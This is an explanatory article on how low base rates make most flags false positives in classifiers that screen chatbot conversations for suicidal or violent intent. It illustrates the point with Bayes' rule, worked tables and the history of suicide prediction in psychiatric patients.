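# Base rates and false positives in classifiers that detect distress or dangerous intent in chatbot conversations

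## Why an accurate test for something rare flags mostly false positives

Companies that run AI chatbots screen their users' conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, severe distress, or plans to hurt other people. They use a classifier, a program that scores each conversation and flags it when the score passes a chosen threshold. The chatbot may then show a crisis line number, or the company may pass the conversation to a more cautious model or a human reviewer. In some cases of threatened violence, the company may call the police.

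Before deployment, developers usually test a classifier on conversations that clinicians or trained reviewers have already sorted into true cases and non-cases. They compare each flag with these reference labels to determine whether it is right or wrong. Because a random sample of ordinary conversations would contain hardly any true cases, developers tend to use an "enriched" test set, with a far higher proportion of true cases than the deployment traffic, meaning the conversations the classifier screens in real use. This difference alone can mean that nearly all of a classifier's flags are right in testing but nearly all are wrong in deployment.

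Take a classifier that flags 95% of true cases and correctly leaves alone 95% of everything else. Its developer tries it on 2,000 conversations, half of them true cases:

| Test set | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,000 flags, 950 are right. Now the same classifier screens a million conversations, of which 0.15% are true cases. (The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it is the estimated share of weekly users, not of conversations, who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent; here it only supplies a realistic order of magnitude.)

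| Deployment traffic | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 49,925 | 51,350 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 948,575 | 948,650 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier still catches 95% of the true cases, or 1,425, and still wrongly flags 5% of the other 998,500, or 49,925. As a result, only 2.8% of its flags are correct.

All the standard measures come out of this two-by-two table:

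| Measure | How to compute it | Test set | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | true cases ÷ everything screened | 50% | 0.15% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | flagged true cases ÷ all true cases | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | unflagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | flagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases | 5% | 5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | flagged true cases ÷ everything flagged | 95% | 2.8% |
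| Negative predictive value | unflagged non-cases ÷ everything unflagged | 95% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ everything screened | 95% | 95% |

The false positive rate is the percentage of people not at risk whom the classifier flags. Its name is unfortunate because it is easily mistaken for the percentage of flags that are wrong. In this traffic, the false positive rate is 5%, although 97% of the flags are false positives.

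Sensitivity is calculated only from true cases and specificity only from non-cases, so adding another million harmless conversations would leave both unchanged. Precision is calculated from all flagged conversations, which can include both, so it depends on the numbers of true cases and non-cases, which somebody chose when building the test set. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, call the prevalence in such a study "artificial". For example, a researcher who examines 100 people with a disease and 100 without it has set the prevalence at 50%. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, point out that a doctor with a test result wants to know whether it is right, and that sensitivity and specificity do not give that information because both are calculated from patients already known to be ill or well.

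A classifier can therefore have "high precision" on one population and still produce mostly false positives on another. The 95% and the 2.8% are both correct precision figures, but for populations with different prevalence. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it can't be high on the traffic itself if most flags there are false. A precision figure is incomplete without the prevalence in the population it was measured on.

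### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Write $p$ for the prevalence, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate. Out of $N$ conversations, $pN$ are true cases, and the classifier flags $s\,pN$ of them. The remaining $(1-p)N$ are not, and it flags $f(1-p)N$ of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and the $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

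This is Bayes' rule. The developer knows how likely a true case is to be flagged, and uses the rule to find how likely a flagged conversation is to be a true case. With the numbers above, $s\,p$ is 0.95 × 0.0015 = 0.001425 and $f(1-p)$ is 0.05 × 0.9985 = 0.049925. Their sum is 0.05135, so the probability that a flagged conversation is a true case is 0.001425 ÷ 0.05135, or 2.8%.

When $p$ is tiny, $1-p$ is nearly 1, so false flags make up about 5% of the traffic however rare the true cases get, while true flags shrink in proportion to $p$. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which $s$ and $f$ stay fixed and precision goes to zero as $p$ does, "even if accuracy and recall look good".

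A second form of the rule is easier to use, and most of the conversions below need nothing else. Odds compare the cases with the non-cases directly: a prevalence of $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds that a flagged conversation is a true case equal the odds before the flag multiplied by $s/f$, the positive likelihood ratio. In the example, this ratio is 95% ÷ 5% = 19. The flag therefore raises the odds from 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666, to 19 to 666, or about 1 to 35. There are about 35 false flags for each true one.

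The ratio in the formula describes the classifier, and the odds before the flag describe the population. Although most flags are wrong, a flag is still informative because it raises the chance of a true case from 0.15% to 2.8%, more than eighteenfold. Whether that increase justifies acting depends on what the company would do and to whom.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) describes how to apply likelihood ratios to two tests in sequence. The odds after a positive first test become the starting odds for the second, and a second positive result multiplies them by that test's likelihood ratio. Suppose the company passes all 51,350 flagged conversations to a second classifier, also with a likelihood ratio of 19. For conversations that both classifiers flag, the odds rise from 1:35 to 19:35, a precision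 of about 35%. This calculation is valid only if the two classifiers err independently, both among true cases and among non-cases. Two programs reading the same text will probably share many of their mistakes, so the actual precision is probably lower than 35%.

### Converting a published precision to another prevalence

On a balanced test set, the odds before a flag are 1 to 1, so the odds after a flag equal the likelihood ratio. A published precision of 95% on such a set means odds of 95 to 5, or a likelihood ratio of 19. With only that figure, a reader can estimate the odds that a flag is correct in any other population by multiplying the odds in that population by 19.

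If the test set was not balanced, one extra step removes its prevalence first. With $P$ for the published precision:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{1-p_{\text{test}}}{p_{\text{test}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}}$$

Suppose a competing product is advertised as having 90% precision, measured on a test set with 20% true cases. The odds that a conversation is a true case are 1 to 4 before a flag and 9 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 36. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the product's precision would be 5.1%, compared with 2.8% for the classifier advertised at 95%, so its flags would be more trustworthy despite its lower advertised figure.

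*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) explains that researchers who build a test set for something rare often keep every example of the rare class and discard most of the common one, which makes the precision they report too optimistic. The practice is understandable, because at a prevalence of 0.15%, reviewers would have to read about 333,000 randomly sampled conversations to collect 500 true cases. The paper suggests keeping the enriched set, estimating what precision would be at the real prevalence, and preferably plotting it over a range of prevalences.

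*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision in three pools of data. In the first two, 100% and 82% of the items were true cases, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of the items were true cases, and precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for that pool, using its prevalence and sensitivity and a single false positive rate for the detector. The detector was poor in all three pools, with a likelihood ratio of about 2, so it flagged true cases only about twice as readily as other items. In the pool where every item was a true case, every flag was correct regardless of how good the detector was.

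Prevalence can even change which classifier looks better. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows this for common summary metrics, and argues that a precision-recall curve (precision plotted against recall as the threshold moves) has little value without the class ratio. Suppose a cautious classifier catches only 60% of true cases but wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. On a balanced set, its F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the classifier from the tables. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the cautious classifier scores higher, 0.15 to 0.05, but it misses 600 of the 1,500 true cases, while the other misses 75. A team might reasonably prefer either, but it would not see this tradeoff if it chose by the balanced-set score.

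### How low the false positive rate has to be

The table below gives the precision of a classifier with 95% sensitivity at several prevalences and specificities.

| Prevalence | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.9% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.15% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 58.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.94% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

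A specificity of 99% is excellent when prevalence is 10%, but at a prevalence of 0.15%, seven in eight flags are wrong. At a prevalence of 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000, slightly more than half of flags are wrong even if the classifier wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, has used rapid Covid tests to show the public how the share of correct positive results falls when fewer of the people tested have the virus. With a test that has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 81.6% of positive results are correct if 10% of the people tested have the virus, but only 2.0% are correct if 0.05% have it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites this example.

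The point at which flags become more often right than wrong follows directly from the odds form. Most flags are right when true flags outnumber false ones, that is, when $s\,p > f(1-p)$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$f < s \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For half its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.15%, a classifier with 95% sensitivity can wrongly flag at most about 0.14% of harmless conversations (0.95 × 0.0015 / 0.9985), or about one in 700. The classifier in the example wrongly flags one in 20, so it would need to cut its false positives by a factor of 35.

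When a classifier looks for something rare, better sensitivity hardly improves precision, and nearly all the possible gain comes from flagging fewer harmless conversations. If the classifier caught every true case but its false positive rate stayed at 5%, precision would rise from 2.8% to 2.9%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise precision to 12.5%.

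*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which covers tools that predict violent crime, states the same condition as a minimum likelihood ratio. For half its flags to be correct, a tool needs a ratio of at least $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the prevalence. That is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 666 at 0.15%. A precision of 90% at 0.15% requires a ratio nine times as high, about 6,000. The paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, in Broward County, Florida. The base rate there was 17.3%, far higher than in chatbot traffic, and the odds form still gives a precision of only about 47%.

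A ROC curve, a popular way of reporting results, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Neither quantity depends on prevalence, which is why *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* prefers the curve when a test set cannot reproduce the real class ratio, as long as researchers discuss that ratio. But at a prevalence of 0.15%, a false positive rate above about 0.15% produces mostly false flags, even with perfect sensitivity. Because the curve's horizontal axis runs to 100%, the part where most flags could be correct is too narrow to see, and the curve can look close to ideal without showing how the classifier performs there.

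A false positive rate that small is also hard to measure. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 non-cases. If the classifier wrongly flags one of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the projected precision at a prevalence of 0.15% is 59%. If it wrongly flags two, the projected precision is 42%. A single conversation, perhaps one on which two reviewers would have disagreed, determines whether most flags are projected to be right or wrong. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* likewise finds that the required size of a test set grows with the imbalance. In the extreme case, a precision of 100% on a small test set implies an infinite likelihood ratio, which is not credible.

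### Why accuracy and negative predictive value say little

The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 95% on the traffic. A program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99.85%, because it would be right about all 998,500 non-cases and would miss only the 1,500 people it was meant to find. Accuracy weighs every conversation equally, so at low prevalence it nearly equals specificity.

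The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged conversations that are harmless, is misleading in a similar way. In the example it is 99.99%, and a company could truthfully announce that more than 9,999 in 10,000 of the conversations it did not flag contained no crisis. But a program that never flags anything would reach 99.85%, as would flagging by coin toss, so the 99.99% should be compared with that figure. The rate of true cases is 1 in 667 among all conversations and about 1 in 12,600 among unflagged ones. This is a real improvement, but it is already clear from the sensitivity of 95%, which means that 75 people out of 1,500 go unnoticed.

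### Where the measures come from, and what the arithmetic assumes

Serologists were assessing the sensitivity and specificity of syphilis tests early in the twentieth century. The usual reference for the two measures in their present sense is Yerushalmy (1947), *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, a study of X-ray screening for tuberculosis. Yerushalmy defined sensitivity as the probability of correctly diagnosing a positive case, and specificity as the probability of correctly diagnosing a negative one. Most of the paper is about the more basic problem that nobody knew for certain who was positive. Five expert readers went through the same 1,256 films. One found 50 people with signs suggestive of tuberculosis and another found 100. A reader who went through the films twice missed 22% of the cases on the first reading that they called positive on the second.

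Reference labels for chatbot conversations have the same weakness, and it is worse when true cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations as true cases, a million conversations will include almost 1,000 mislabeled ones alongside the 1,500 real cases.

In a 1966 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Thomas Vecchio described the "predictive value" of a test and worked out how it falls when doctors use the test on unselected people, few of whom have the disease.

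The conversions so far assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same on real traffic as on the test set. In medicine this is often a fair approximation, but it can fail when the mix of patients changes. A treadmill stress test, for instance, has a different sensitivity in patients with severe disease of three coronary arteries than in patients with mild disease of one. Similarly, a classifier's false positive rate can be higher on real traffic than on the test set if the harmless conversations in the test set are easier to recognise as harmless. This has happened with classifiers for suicide risk.

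*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) provides an example from software. It tests models that look for signs of bad practice in the scripts programmers use to automate their work. One model had a precision of 88.45% on a balanced benchmark, which would fall to about 46% at a prevalence of 10% if its error rates held. On a separate set of older scripts, with a prevalence of 31.5%, the same error rates would have meant a precision of 77.9%. The measured precision was 71.7%, and the false positive rate was 14.86%, up from 9.47% on the benchmark. Adjusting for prevalence gave an estimate much closer to the measured precision than the benchmark figure was, but still too high. An adjusted precision is best treated as a first estimate until someone has checked a sample of real flags.

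### How doctors read the same numbers

This mathematics is simple, but people who work with test results for a living get it wrong most of the time. In the classic demonstration, in 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked a group of physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing is known about the person's symptoms. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reprints the question.

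Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being ill. Eighteen per cent of the physicians gave this answer, while 45% answered 95%, which is the test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, and 2% is correct only if the test detects almost everyone who is ill. But a lower sensitivity would make the correct answer even smaller, so the omission doesn't justify answering 95%.

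Arjun Manrai and colleagues at Harvard Medical School repeated the question word for word in 2014. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 of 61 medical students, physicians and other hospital staff answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians. The most common answer was again 95%.

A related mistake is to treat a test's sensitivity as its precision. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem that David Eddy gave physicians. In the problem, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at between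 70% and 80%.

Hoffrage and colleagues, among them the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, blame the presentation more than the reader. Their remedy is what they call natural frequencies: the counts that someone would collect by watching cases arrive one after another. In that form, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The answer is 8 out of 103, and it takes one addition to get there. The counts already contain the base rate, so the reader cannot forget to put it in. (The two-by-two tables at the start of this section are in this form.)

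Giving the numbers as natural frequencies (counts of people) can greatly improve doctors' answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 48 physicians a problem about screening for colon cancer, half with percentages and half with natural frequencies. One of the 24 physicians given percentages came near the right answer, about 5%, while 16 of the 24 given frequencies found it. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes another study, in which 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved the mammogram problem when it was stated in probabilities. After they were trained to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% solved it.

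Those are the favourable results, and some of the comparisons overstate the method's benefit. Johnson and Tubau compare the 18% from 1978 with a 72% success rate that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby obtained with a frequency version of the same question, but that version also stated that the test catches every case, which the original left the physicians to guess. Pooled results are more modest. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems in probabilities and 24% in natural frequencies, so about three in four still failed with the easier format.

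The odds form is no better than natural frequencies for teaching people to interpret a single test. In a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students, Schulz and colleagues found that 36.2% got the right answer with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. For two positive tests in a row, the odds form did better, with 10.6% correct compared with 4.9% for natural frequencies, but about nine in ten students using it still got the answer wrong.

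People can be confident in their wrong answers to diagnostic problems, which should worry anyone who gives these figures to a decision-maker. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, all in percentages, and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% answered wrongly. On a scale from −4 (certain and wrong) to +4 (certain and right), the physicians averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents (−0.15 against −1.24), but both groups were small, and even the senior group's average was below zero.

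Clinicians also tend to overestimate the base rate. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a survey using common primary-care scenarios, resident physicians, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease both before and after testing. Teaching them Bayes' rule would fix only part of this error, because applying the rule to too high a prevalence gives too high a precision.

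## Predicting suicide in psychiatric patients, 1954 to 2025

Psychiatrists faced this problem decades before anyone screened chatbot conversations. They wanted to predict which patients would kill themselves, so that staff could keep those patients in hospital, watch them more closely or see them sooner after discharge. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. *Suicide Risk Assessment* (Carter and Spittal, 2018) puts the rate after discharge from a psychiatric ward at about 0.5% a year.

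Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the general argument that an event's rarity limits how well anyone can predict it. Alex Pokorny, who later ran the best-known study of suicide prediction, gave a numerical example using a hypothetical test far better than any that existed. The test flags 99% of the patients who will die by suicide and correctly clears 99% of the rest. In a group of 100,000 patients, 500 of whom will die by suicide, it flags 495 of those 500 and 995 of the other 99,500, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

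With the same imaginary test, 96% of flags would be right in a group with a suicide rate of 20%, but only 1.3% in the general American population, where the rate is about 13 per 100,000. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes both figures from Bryan.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, set a general standard for psychological tests. A test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rates alone. If 0.5% of patients die by suicide, the best prediction from the base rate is that none will, which is right for 99.5% of patients. Pokorny's imaginary test is right for 99%, so it does not meet this standard.

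A test makes more correct decisions than predicting that nobody will die only if its true flags outnumber its false ones. So for any outcome with a base rate below 50%, Meehl and Rosen's standard amounts to requiring a precision above 50%. The standard also treats a missed suicide and a false alarm as equally serious mistakes. Few doctors would accept this, and much of the later disagreement is about it.

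Meehl and Rosen complained that developers of psychological tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most tests were useful. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they also noticed colleagues treating the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy. The physicians Eddy studied made the same mistake with mammograms.

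Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argued that only predictors based on a single index overpredict. Their example combines three variables and correctly identifies 70% of cases and 100% of non-cases, at a base rate of 100 per 100,000. This rule would have perfect precision, but only because it produces no false positives. At a specificity of 99.9%, its precision would be about 41%. Combining variables helps only as far as it lowers the false positive rate, and how far it does so in practice is an empirical question.

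### Pokorny's 4,800 patients

Pokorny followed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric service of the Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. Staff rated them on a wide range of instruments, including most of those previously reported to predict suicide. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) reports that many items correlated substantially with later suicides or attempts. Pokorny then tried to identify which patients these would be, using single items, factor scores (which merge related items into one number) and discriminant functions (weighted combinations of items chosen to separate two groups). Every method missed many cases and produced too many false positives to be workable.

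Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, give the result for one high-risk group, which Pokorny defined by a combination of risk factors and followed for five years:

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

Of the 803 patients predicted to die by suicide, 30 did, a precision of 3.7%. Those 30 were 45% of all the patients who died by suicide, which is the sensitivity. The predictions were correct for 83% of patients, but predicting no suicides at all would have been correct for 98.6%.

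Another of Pokorny's scoring systems identified 35 of 63 suicides and produced 1,206 false positives, a precision of 2.8%. Kachur and DiGuiseppi report this version in *Screening for Suicide Risk*, a chapter they drafted for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening. This more sensitive system identified five more suicides than the other one but produced 433 more false positives. The comparison is approximate because the two totals of suicides differ slightly.

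Pokorny would have accepted a test that missed half of all suicides if it found the other half without false positives. Pokorny considered the available tests unfeasible because they meant labeling up to a quarter of all patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% were.

Later studies had similar or worse results. Goldstein and colleagues followed 1,906 patients with mood disorders, and none of the 46 who died by suicide had been in the high-risk group. Kessler and colleagues had far better data, from detailed US Army personnel records on soldiers leaving military psychiatric hospitals, and used statistical methods from artificial intelligence. They put 2,689 of 53,769 admissions, the top 5%, in a high-risk group. Of these, 36 (1.3%) were followed by suicide within 12 months.

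The Army's model was much better than Pokorny's, even though its positive predictive value was lower (1.3%, compared with 3.7%). Nielssen and colleagues report that suicide was 22 times as common in the Army model's high-risk group as in the rest, which implies about 31 suicides among the other 51,080 admissions. These counts give a positive likelihood ratio of about 11, compared with 2.7 for Pokorny's high-risk group. The Army model's predictive value was still lower because the base rate was about 0.12% over one year, compared with about 1.4% over five years in Pokorny's study.

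A hospital deciding whether to send someone home cares about an even shorter period. Teismann and colleagues worked out what happens to patients leaving psychiatric wards as the period shrinks, assuming a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79% throughout:

| Period after discharge | Base rate of suicide | Precision | False positives per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | 1.28% | about 77 |
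| 3 months | 0.28% | 0.74% | about 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | 0.45% | about 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | 0.15% | about 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | 0.02% | about 4,600 |

These figures are modelled, and the one-day row is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The assumption of constant error rates is debatable, since a patient's state today might predict suicide tomorrow better than suicide next year. But to keep precision at 1.28% over a single day, a tool would need a likelihood ratio about 60 times as high as the one in the table.

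### Machine learning

Researchers hoped that machine learning would do better, because an algorithm can weigh thousands of variables and their interactions. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies to see whether it had. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

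Cohort studies look at everyone in a defined group and count who later has the outcome. For suicide, the 12 estimates from these studies gave a pooled sensitivity of 45%, specificity of 95% and likelihood ratio of 9.9. At the review's base rate of 0.7%, precision was 6%. The cohort studies of self-harm gave nearly the same error rates, but precision was 17% because self-harm was three times as common.

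Case-control studies instead start with people who have already had the outcome and choose others to compare them with, often in equal numbers. This makes them similar to enriched test sets. For self-harm, their pooled sensitivity was 82%, compared with 46% in cohort studies. Their area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, was 0.93, compared with 0.80. The difference is probably because the task was easier in some of these studies. One Turkish team, for instance, compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Prevalence alone cannot explain the difference, because it affects neither measure.

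That study had a precision of 83.5% on 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide. A large American study of suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit had a precision of 0.3%, even though its model had the higher likelihood ratio, 11.0 compared with 6.2. Coley and colleagues tested another American model on 3.75 million records. Its likelihood ratio was about 850, far above the pooled figures, but 86% of its flags were wrong.

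Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision an algorithm would have over one year in different populations. A likelihood ratio of 10 is about equal to the better pooled results, and 50 is well above them.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Precision at a ratio of 10 | Precision at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
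| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

The reviewers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets intensive treatment, and no better than the traditional risk scales. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, which weakens the evidence. But flaws in studies of this kind more often overstate a test's accuracy than understate it, so there is little reason to expect the algorithms to be much more accurate than the studies found.

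The algorithms are "no better than the older scales" in some ways, but at the same base rate, a flag from an algorithm is about three times as likely to be right. An earlier meta-analysis by Large and colleagues covered 37 studies that combined at least two variables to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Its pooled precision for suicide was 5.5%, almost the same as the algorithms' 6%, but the studies followed patients for more than five years on average, so more suicides had time to occur. The older tools had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. At the 0.7% base rate that Spittal and colleagues used, the older tools' precision would be 1.8%.

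Some of this gain comes from a stricter threshold. The older tools wrongly flagged about a fifth of the patients who did not die, and the algorithms wrongly flagged about a twentieth, but the algorithms also missed more of the patients who did die. The pooled likelihood ratio for suicide is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 3.8 to 21.9. Machine learning seems to have improved the flags somewhat but made little practical difference, since 94% of them were still wrong.

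More data would help only up to a point. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) recommend at least ten cases of the outcome for each risk factor studied. They mention a study with 2,978 risk factors and 222 suicide-related events, where the rule would have required almost 30,000 events. A bigger database can fix that shortage, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio needed for a given precision. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a ratio of 11 to reach 10% precision.

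Clinicians' own judgement also predicts poorly. When clinicians predicted which patients would return to hospital after self-harm, a pooled analysis found a sensitivity of 31%, a precision of 22% and a likelihood ratio of 1.67. Carter and Spittal suggest that clinicians may not notice this because about 98% of patients treated for self-harm are still alive a year later. A clinician who sends most of them home as low risk will therefore nearly always seem to have been right.

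### What a weak prediction is good for

Murphy (1984), in *The Prediction of Suicide*, accepted that any profile of future suicides will identify too many false positives, but held that doctors can still recognise and treat people at increased risk. This is a more modest task than predicting individual suicides. Pokorny's high-risk patients died by suicide at about four times the rate of the others, but nobody could say which 30 of the 803 would die. Since suicide is closely tied to certain psychiatric illnesses, a doctor who treats those illnesses well may prevent some deaths without ever knowing which patients would otherwise have died.

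Murphy added that prevention "generates no data". If a doctor flags a patient and treatment saves the patient's life, the patient is counted as a false positive. This is a reasonable objection to taking 3.7% at face value, but probably a minor one. Carter and Spittal cite an analysis of repeat self-harm which assumed that every patient accepted treatment and that it worked as well as any proven treatment. Even then, the base rate without treatment would have been only 1% to 2% higher, too little to make the predictions clinically useful.

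The harm caused by low precision depends on what staff do with a flag. In Pokorny's study, keeping every high-risk patient in hospital would have meant detaining, possibly for years, about 26 people who were not going to kill themselves for each one who was. Nielssen and colleagues argue that assessed suicide risk alone never justifies involuntary detention. Less drastic responses can also do harm, such as when clinicians postpone trauma treatment or restrict a patient's movements because of a high-risk label.

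Fanshawe and Fazel argue that a rise in estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be informative alongside a clinical assessment, even though most people at that level will not die by suicide. It could prompt safety planning, in which patient and clinician agree on what to do in a crisis. Carter and Spittal, who otherwise oppose sorting patients by risk, cite a rule of thumb that precision should exceed 80% before a flag is used to decide who gets an intervention. They would consider lower precision when the intervention is inexpensive, effective and unlikely to do harm.

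Nielssen and colleagues make the good point that if help is effective and harmless, it is hard to justify refusing it to patients rated low-risk, who accounted for 37 of Pokorny's 67 suicides. They want hospitals to give every patient a decent standard of care, including safer wards and treatment in the weeks after discharge. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence likewise tells clinicians not to use risk categories to decide whom to treat or discharge.

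This works when there is enough help for everyone. When there isn't, someone has to choose who gets it, and a weak prediction may be better than none. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which regular contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the test used to allocate it had at least 17% sensitivity at 95% specificity. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. The pooled algorithms' sensitivity was 45%, above both minimums. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide would still miss out. That is a strong argument against making a flag the only route to treatment, but a weaker one against using it to offer some people extra help.

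### Suicidal thoughts now and a death later

In all these studies, a true case is someone who later dies by suicide or, in some, goes to hospital after harming themselves. A classifier that reads conversations usually has to detect whether someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts, so their 6% does not measure how well software can do that.

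Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. Kachur and DiGuiseppi cite surveys from around 1990 in which nearly 30% of American high school students said they had seriously thought about killing themselves. Among more than 80,000 people who filled in a depression questionnaire, about 10 in 3,000 of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day died by suicide over the next four years, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who reported none. A detector that perfectly identified the people with these near-daily thoughts would have 100% precision for frequent thoughts of death or self-harm, but only about 0.3% for suicide within four years.

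The same gap appears among chatbot users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If users died by suicide at the general American rate, about 1 in 400,000 would die that week, so the signs would be roughly 600 times as common as the deaths. In the earlier example, 2.8% of the classifier's flags correctly identified the signs. If its likelihood ratio were the same for deaths, which is a generous assumption, about one flag in 21,000 would be followed by the user's suicide within the week.

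Clinicians have good reasons to respond to suicidal thoughts whether or not the thoughts predict a death. Teismann and colleagues describe an approach in which the clinician asks how often the thoughts come, how intense and controllable they are, and whether there is a plan, and treats the patient on that basis. They compare suicidal thoughts to chest pain, which doctors investigate without first predicting a heart attack. Someone who thought about suicide every day and was alive ten years later was not a false alarm in this sense, because they needed help at the time.

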